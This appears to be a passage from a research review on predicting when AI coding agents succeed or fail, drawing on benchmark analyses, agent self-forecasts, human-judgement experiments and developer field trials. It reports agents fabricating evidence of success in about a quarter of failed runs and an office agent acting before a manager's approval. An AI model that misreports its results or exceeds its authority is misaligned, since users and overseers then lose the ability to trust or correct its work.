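| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Agent's ability and the request | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
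| The same, plus repository and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Model fitted to all outcomes, including those it predicts | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

These AUCs are not directly comparable with a developer's AUC for one agent, because they are calculated across runs by different agents. An agent's average success rate contains no information about individual tasks, but it still scores well above 0.5 here because stronger agents succeed more often. For a single agent, it would score exactly 0.5. The gains from one row to the next are more informative. Adding the request improves prediction on three of the four benchmarks, while on GSO it adds nothing and the reference solution helps most.

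Predictions got worse when the kind of work changed. When trained on the other three benchmarks, the best version reached an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.571 for a predictor that used only each model's success rate. A developer who uses a familiar agent for unfamiliar work faces a similar problem.

A new agent on familiar tasks is much easier to predict. When the data already included the model and the scaffold separately, the formula predicted the new combination's results on SWE-bench Verified with an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 from using each task's average success rate among other agents. Experience with one agent should therefore remain useful after a switch to another, at least for judging which tasks are harder. The formula assumes that each task has a single difficulty for all agents. It also assumes that a given scaffold helps every model equally, which Ge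 and colleagues warn may stop being true as companies train models for particular scaffolds.

### What agents predict about themselves

An agent can read the request and the repository before it starts, just as a user can. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

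Some models became more cautious after failing. In a second experiment, each model received nine consecutive job offers, and it gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and began to make a profit, although its AUC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

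Kaddour and colleagues studied full coding runs on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in February 2026. They had each model estimate the chance of success before the run and again when reviewing the finished patch. The last column gives the results when they told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the run | AUC before the run | AUC after the run | AUC after looking for bugs |
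|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's overconfidence alone adds (0.77 − 0.22)², or about 0.30, to its Brier score. Forecasting the 22% success rate for every task would score 0.17. A user who knows only that rate can therefore make better forecasts than Gemini.

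All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the run than in the standard review afterwards, even though they had more information by then. The differences are small, and with 100 tasks they could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, involving a browser's dark mode, the forecast before the run was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. After the run, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

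Looking for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods tested. It reduced the average gap between the stated probability of success and the actual success rate from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it cost about twice as much per patch, and the models remained overconfident.

Forecasts during a run moved in opposite directions in the two studies. When Kaddour and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 its partial runs, its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The fall was nearly as large for runs that failed as for runs that succeeded. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a forecast after each action they took, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The difference may come from inspecting a run rather than carrying it out, but the studies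 also used different models and tasks. In neither study did seeing more of the run reliably help models tell successful runs from failed ones. In Barkan and colleagues' study, only four of ten models had a clearly higher AUC after finishing than at the first step.

Rescaling an agent's forecasts can correct overconfidence without improving discrimination. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) rescaled the forecasts of older models such as CodeLlama, which wrote code in a single step. Brier scores improved a great deal, but on one benchmark the forecasts were still hardly better than quoting the base rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was too high under all three methods it tested, but still useful for ranking.

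The newest models have not clearly become better judges of finished code. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect ones. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, so it is unknown how people would do on the same tasks. They note that getting a baseline for long coding tasks would be expensive.

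### How much identical runs differ

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs by giving agents each simulated office task three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, had a 68.2% success rate on a single run. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, the agent played a television programming director on a day when a network broadcast displaced an advertiser's show. It did everything correctly in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser new airtime before the sales manager had approved it.

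About 34% of tasks had mixed results, so even a forecaster who knew the true chance of success for every task could expect a Brier score no better than roughly 0.11. Predicting 68.2% every time would score 0.22, so that forecaster's skill would be only about 0.5.

Outcomes on coding tasks seem to depend less on chance. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs by four combinations of model and scaffold in *Continue or Restart?*. Between 71% and 82% of the variation in outcomes was between tasks, and the rest was between runs of the same task. That share is roughly the highest skill anyone could achieve when predicting outcomes before the run. For the August 2026 study of task features, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a similar limit of about 0.8. The study's model had a skill of about 0.35 at predicting single runs, or 0.31 without the reference solution.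 The features therefore miss much of the information that could in principle predict which tasks will fail, and a knowledgeable developer might be able to see some of it.

Removing the deliberate randomness from a model's output doesn't make its results repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran web-development agents at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Between two sets of runs, one model's pass-or-fail result changed on 11.5% of tasks, and another's changed on 12.7%. Results can vary more on harder work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of varied coding tasks, agents often solved only a third to a half as many tasks in all three runs as they solved at least once.

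An agent's overall performance can be steady even when its results on particular tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1 through 32 test scenarios five times. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but half the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. A user could quickly learn how often such an agent fails and still find its results on borderline tasks unpredictable.

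### Errors that start early and stay hidden

If chance decides part of the outcome during the run, a user might hope to predict the result by watching. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied where 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench went wrong. The agents were built on seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run, two people identified the error that eventually caused the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

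The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a project. Unchecked assumptions like this one were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 31% of decisive errors.

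The annotators knew how each run had ended, which makes the decisive error easier to find. To test whether failure can be recognized during a run, Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each was already beyond recovery. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. Its warnings were usually right, but in fewer than one in ten failures did it give one before the run became unrecoverable.

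Seeing an agent make an error is also weak evidence that it will fail. In the same study, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. How the agent responded to errors was more informative. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to a visible error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. The agent's final report is also unreliable, since the agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually after recovery had become impossible.

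Srinivasan and colleagues tested early prediction more strictly by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Their predictors saw the first 20,000 tokens (units of text about the length of a short word) of each run. By then, the agent had run tests in 88% of runs in the main dataset and edited code in a third. Simple counts of the agent's actions and a language model trained for the purpose both gave an AUC of about 0.50, or roughly chance, for predicting which attempt at a given task would fail, although they could separate hard tasks from easy ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found a similar pattern after rewarding a small model for accurate forecasts in text-based games. The model's calibration improved greatly, and it could identify tasks it was likely to fail from the first step, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts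 from bad ones.

An unusually long run is a doubtful sign that an agent is failing. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that an agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but when they compared different agents on the same task, the longer runs were more likely to succeed. A long run may therefore show mainly that the task is hard. Agents that read more of the code before editing and did more testing succeeded more often, but how much they did so depended on the agent rather than the difficulty of the task. These behaviors may therefore help a user choose an agent, but not tell whether a particular run is going wrong.

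Stopping a run that looks likely to fail can even make results worse. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and compared letting them continue with restarting those that looked likely to fail. At their main budget, continuing solved more tasks at lower average cost for all four combinations of model and scaffold. A fresh attempt had to repeat the exploration with less of the budget left.

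### From one request to twenty

A prediction that holds for one request can be badly wrong for a series of requests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents completed about 95% of single requests on code written by human developers. When each agent had to build on its own earlier work for 20 requests, only 51% of the sequences ended with every test passing. In 39% of the sequences, the agent got every request right the first time and never broke earlier work.

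Multiplying the success rates of individual requests accounts for the 39%. If each request has a 4.5% chance of introducing a failure, the chance of completing 20 requests without one is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. A developer who correctly gives each request a 95% chance of success should therefore expect most long sequences to contain a mistake. More sequences than that finish with working code because some recover, but the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

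The chance of success also depends on the state of the code. Across the ten models, requests succeeded 91% to 97% of the time when no earlier request was still failing, and 61% to 83% of the time when three or more were. Part of this gap exists because difficult requests tend to occur together. But when agents attempted the same requests on both versions of the code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code containing an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' own code.

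Checking an agent's work between requests can make later requests more likely to succeed. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed them one attempt at repair. This raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%, and once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. A developer can therefore keep using the agent's single-request success rate as her starting point if she has tested the earlier work, but should lower her prediction with each new request if she hasn't.

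## Laboratory experiments on where people expect an AI system to succeed

Nobody appears to have asked developers to predict a coding agent's results task by task and then scored their answers. Searches of recent preprints found only O'Brien's 2025 proposal for such a test. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* predicts success from the properties of tasks, and other researchers have asked agents to predict their own success. It is unknown how developers' predictions would compare with either.

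The closest evidence comes from experiments with chat models, trivia partners and simulated classifiers. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and none of the systems edited code. The experiments can still show how people use a few observed results to form an expectation about the next task, which developers also have to do.

### What one answer tells people about the next

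A user can try a system on only a few tasks before deciding what else to give it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people extrapolate from such trials. They call this the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

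Each survey participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover academic and professional subjects and reasoning puzzles.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. The resulting 18,972 judgements overrepresent cases where one result affects expectations about another, but they provide more information about when this happens.

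Given the two questions and whether the first answer was right, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 when the prediction used only whether the first answer was right. The average predicted chance of revision was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect their expectations about arithmetic. A right answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that the system would answer a hard chemistry question correctly, but a wrong answer lowered it.

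Extrapolation like this can make a better model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may also give it single-variable ones. She may then get more wrong answers than she would from the first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic.

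Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the 2023 generation, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer from each model, and compared these beliefs with the model's actual answers. For a user who delegates any question with more than a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who requires a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored 0.379, below Alpaca's 0.392.

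The reversal is weak evidence because the gap is only 0.013, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, the beliefs are BERT's estimates, and nobody in the study delegated anything. The scores do suggest that people were too confident about the questions each model got wrong. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer weighs 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that people assigned to the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that they gave those questions roughly a 60% chance of success, for the weakest model as well as the strongest.

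Later experiments have used other systems but haven't repeated this comparison, so it is unclear whether the reversal would appear with current models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. Users see a strong agent succeed more often, and each success can raise their confidence both in tasks it will complete and in tasks it will fail. Unlike the participants, a developer sees many results from the same agent, and Vafa and colleagues did not test how people combine several observations.

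### Beliefs about an AI partner's abilities

For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 crowd workers each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics in January 2023. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model, and two thirds of them then learned both true scores. The researchers chose older question-answering models whose accuracy on each topic matched that of the human partners, so that differences between estimates for AI and human partners would reflect people's beliefs about AI rather than real differences in performance.

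Without this feedback, participants expected an AI partner to answer 3.0 more questions per set correctly than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Those who received feedback adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still expected the more accurate AI partners to score about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. The less accurate partners scored about three questions per set below the average participant, but participants still expected about the same score from these partners as from themselves.

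To find out what people had learned about particular topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, as Ge and colleagues did for agents, but with perceived rather than actual ability and difficulty. They compared a model that gave each partner a single perceived ability with one that gave it a separate perceived ability for each topic. The second model predicted held-out estimates better, so people noticed that their partners were stronger on some topics than on others.

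Participants expected an AI partner's abilities across topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the true correlations were similar for both. When a weak AI partner did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including video games and mathematics, where they had already been underestimating it. After four rounds, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

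Developers who think this way would miss real differences between kinds of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,000 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged changes to documentation, build files and automated build-and-test settings most often, and performance improvements and bug fixes least often. A developer who has watched an agent fail to speed up a slow query may then wrongly decide not to let it update the documentation. But merge rates are only a rough guide to success, because some pull requests went unmerged for reasons such as duplicating existing work or adding a feature nobody wanted.

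The trivia result may also be out of date, because the experiment took place about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience with language models. Participants saw only scores, whereas a developer can read the agent's code and see what kind of mistake it made.

### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

People know roughly which tasks are hard for other people, and it is natural to assume that the same tasks are hard for a machine. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, observed that researchers had estimated perceived difficulty for people and for AI separately, and proposed an experiment to compare the two directly. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured how far people project one onto the other. In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI is a weighted average:

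perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

A λ of 0 means that the person judges the AI correctly, and a λ of 1 means that the person assumes exactly the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

In the model, people also attribute all of a system's results to a single underlying ability, so they take a failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and a success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability. This reasoning works well for students taking a test, but it goes wrong when the tasks that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for the AI.

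Dreyfuss and Raux tested people's predictions about ChatGPT with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and its success was practically unrelated to how many people got each problem wrong. The researchers asked 911 people to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them, with a bonus for accuracy.

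The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly ChatGPT's actual success rate. But estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest, while ChatGPT's success rate stayed roughly level, so people overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates were still somewhat related to ChatGPT's results, but much less closely than other participants' estimates were to the results of human test-takers. Varying predictions in ways that don't match outcomes makes a Brier score worse, so many participants would probably have done better by answering 80% every time.

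Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised an earlier estimate. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised expectations more than success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points across the range of difficulty tested. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

Experience did not always correct these beliefs. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. A participant who assumes that problems hard for humans are also hard for the AI sees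 it beat people on the hard problems, concludes that it is more capable, and expects it to beat them on the easy ones too.

The AI's presentation affected participants' choices. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers described it as a neutral black box, 15% ended up giving it both kinds, and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Coding agents usually have a name and a conversational manner, which on this evidence could encourage users to project.

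People may also be less willing to use an AI system after seeing a strange mistake than after seeing an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real but useless answers from a parenting chatbot. In some, the chatbot had misread the question in a way a person might, and in others, in a way few people would. In the paper's hypothetical example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy gets advice on where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or on which baby food is best, which is an odd one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the odd mistakes were weaker evidence of poor quality than people assumed.

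Projection is probably less harmful for coding agents than it was for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, cites reports that agents succeed at half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours. Researchers who describe agents' abilities this way assume that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for agents too. If they are right, a developer who judges tasks by human difficulty would do better than chance. She would still miss the most surprising failures, such as the 12 small fixes in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study that every agent failed to make. She would probably give such tasks a high chance of success and leave the results unchecked.

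### Projecting one's own choices

People also expect an AI to choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied decisions that have no right answer. In January 2025, 300 people made nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to GPT-4o's average choice.

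In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people had chosen themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants gave away 27 of the 100 tokens on average and predicted that the chatbot would give away 32, but GPT-4o gave away 49. A participant who gave away ten tokens more than another also tended to predict that the chatbot would give away about 3.5 more. Participants' choices were also correlated with their predictions for a new problem they had never decided themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. People with more experience of AI did not make clearly better predictions.

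In a later experiment, people projected their own choices onto other people about as much as onto an AI system, but their average predictions about people were much more accurate. Assuming that others share one's tastes leads to smaller errors when their tastes are similar.

This experiment and Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the trivia experiment, people's beliefs about their own ability did little to predict what they expected of an AI partner. But people may believe that an AI is much more capable than they are and still assume that it would make the same choices they would.

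This matters most to developers when a request leaves something out. The developer in Tang and colleagues' study who got endless scrolling instead of pages may have taken page numbers for granted and not mentioned them. The developer would then have mispredicted how the agent would interpret the request, not whether it could write the code.

The effect may be smaller with coding agents. GPT-4o had no information about the person it was choosing for, while a coding agent can read the existing code and the developer's standing instructions, both of which contain evidence of her preferences. However, He and colleagues show in a mathematical model that partly improving the match between an AI's choices and what users want can leave users worse off, because they respond by delegating decisions they should still make themselves.

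### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people take failures on easy tasks as a sign of low ability, such failures should make them less willing to use a system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

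More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a small difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

Failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on hard diagrams did. Whether AI fails on an easy or a hard diagram may therefore affect what people believe about AI without much affecting what they will pay to use it. This could explain why the result differs from that of Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked about beliefs in their laboratory experiment. However, they also found an effect on behaviour with the parenting chatbot.

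Bids varied only weakly with the tool's record. Someone who doesn't mind risk should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The success rate that participants had seen fell much further, from 90% to 50%. The bids may understate participants' confidence in the tool, because participants had to write the prompt themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and because cautious people bid less than a gamble is worth.

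Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of failures if it is easy to see. Both patterns in this experiment were easy to see because all the failures were at one end of the scale. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which failures depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. Coding agents' failures are more like those cases, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a developer would respond to them.

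### Which error boundaries people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's error boundary as a function that returns "true" for each input the system handles correctly and "false" for each one it doesn't. A user's mental model is a second function, which can use only the features the user can see and returns "true" for the inputs on which the user trusts the system. The user relies on the system wrongly wherever the mental model returns "true" and the error boundary returns "false".

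In a game built to study how people learn an AI's error boundary, a simulated AI called Marvin labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Players who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The correct labels were random, so players could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to do the task themselves.

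On average, players improved with practice. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. She needed about 45 rounds to stop making most of her mistakes, even though only two features mattered and she learned the outcome immediately every time.

Three properties affected how well players did:

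- **Simplicity.** Players earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when it took two combinations.
- **Number of visible features.** Performance generally fell as objects had more features that could have explained the errors.
- **Randomness.** Players found it harder to learn a pattern when Marvin was sometimes right about the objects it usually got wrong. When Marvin also made occasional errors elsewhere, they barely improved.

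In the last condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't. Players chose the best action only about half the time, even late in the game. This may be partly because they had little to gain from learning the pattern. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting earns an average of only one cent. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also dropped the quarter of players who performed worst, so the results describe fairly attentive players and may make learning look easier than it is.

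Coding agents resemble the condition that players found hardest, because their results vary between runs of the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues could not tell early in a run whether it would fail, either on tasks that agents usually solved or on tasks they usually failed. Some failures may also look random to a developer because she can't see the cause. For example, two requests can seem equally simple when only one depends on a rule buried elsewhere in the codebase.

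Developers have an advantage over the players. Players could not tell from a small circle why Marvin would get it wrong, but a programmer can guess why an agent might miss a function call that the program builds while it is running. A good explanation for one failure could save her from needing to see dozens more. But her feedback is slower and less complete. Players always found out whether accepting had been a mistake, while a developer who merges a faulty patch may not find out for months, if at all.

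### When an update breaks the user's mental model

Learning a system's error boundary takes time, and an update can move it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients, so her trust in it for those patients is now misplaced.

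The researchers tested this with the Marvin game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For one group of players, the new version made only errors that the old one would have made too. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for instance, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more after the update. For another group, the new version made different kinds of errors, and these players did worse than people who kept the less accurate version. Their results stabilised as they learned the new pattern, so the setback was at least partly temporary.

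To measure how much an update preserves, the paper defines a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower score. The researchers trained one model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 patients' records, and a second from 5,000. The second was better overall, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.68, but it was right about only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more.

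Applying this score to coding agents takes care because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 50% chance on the rest. Comparing one run per task before and after an update that changed nothing would still give an expected compatibility score of about 0.76. A fair comparison would run each version several times on every task and look for tasks whose success rate has fallen.

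Updates to coding agents may do less damage than the hospital example suggests, since the results of Cuadron and Gupta and of Ge and colleagues indicate that largely the same tasks are hard for different agents. If the same is true of successive versions of one agent, a developer's main error after an update will be to expect too many failures, so she will more often waste time checking good work than merge bad work. But both findings come from comparing different agents, not from following one product through its updates. Even if the pattern holds in general, an update can introduce a new error in the one kind of task that a particular developer has stopped checking.

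## Field trials, session logs and surveys of developers

Developers at work know their codebases and have to keep working with the code they accept, so they may predict an agent's failures better than laboratory participants do. The most careful field test of their forecasts is a randomised trial by METR. It tested how well developers predict the time AI will save them, which is related to predicting failure but different from it.

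### Forecasts of time saved

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took, including any changes after code review.

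On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%, although both groups could earn money for accurate forecasts.

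The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones, even though they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Their forecast times had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. These correlations don't measure how well developers could predict which tasks AI would speed up.

Developers may not have learned from experience because they did each task only once, with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. If a task takes two hours with AI, a developer can easily believe it would otherwise have taken two and a half. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time seem shorter. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown itself. Developers could have ignored the AI whenever it didn't help, but they used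 it on 84% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings the researchers labelled.

The slowdown was measured in a narrow setting, where developers who knew their code very well worked on large, mature projects with tools from early 2025. It is also only just distinguishable from no effect. There is stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because they thought it had made them 20% faster, while even the favourable end of the confidence interval has AI making tasks 2% slower.

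This is only indirect evidence about how well developers predict failure, because time spent with AI includes writing the request, waiting, reading the result and repairing it. A developer can save time when the agent fails, if the patch needs only a small repair, and lose time when it succeeds, if being sure of the result takes an hour. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Nobody had asked them which suggestions they expected to reject, so they might have foreseen many of the failures and underestimated the time it would take to deal with them. Asking them before each coin flip for the probability that the AI's first attempt would be usable would have helped to separate errors in predicting failure from errors in estimating time.

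### A second trial and its missing tasks

A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls the trial's data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

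The main problem was that the developers' expectations shaped the sample. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. Time records also became less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

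METR expects these gaps to make AI look less useful than it was. The gaps also remove evidence about the developers' judgement. When a developer withholds a task because they expect AI to do it ten times faster, the trial never tests that prediction. Such strong predictions could be the developers' most accurate or their most inflated.

One person has published a descriptive reanalysis of the trial's public data, which splits the remaining tasks by whether the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. The estimated speedup was about 12% on tasks with such a forecast, 5% on the others and 6% overall. This is consistent with developers having some idea of which tasks would benefit. But the analyst gave no uncertainty interval for the difference, and chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because thresholds of this kind produced larger gaps. Developers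 can also expect to save an hour only on tasks they expect to take longer than that, so the split may partly separate long tasks from short ones.

### How often users correct agents

Session logs show developers working on tasks that no researcher chose or withheld. *SWE-chat* collects sessions from open-source developers who have installed a tool that stores each session alongside the code it produced. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code. In 45.7% of turns, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it was broken. In another 4.5%, they interrupted the agent while it was working. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns.

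Tang and colleagues found a much lower figure, with one episode of misalignment for every 20 user turns in command-line sessions and one for every eight in sessions inside a code editor. About 5,800 of their 8,400 command-line sessions came from an early release of *SWE-chat*, so differences between users can't explain much of the gap between the two studies, and the studies don't provide independent evidence.

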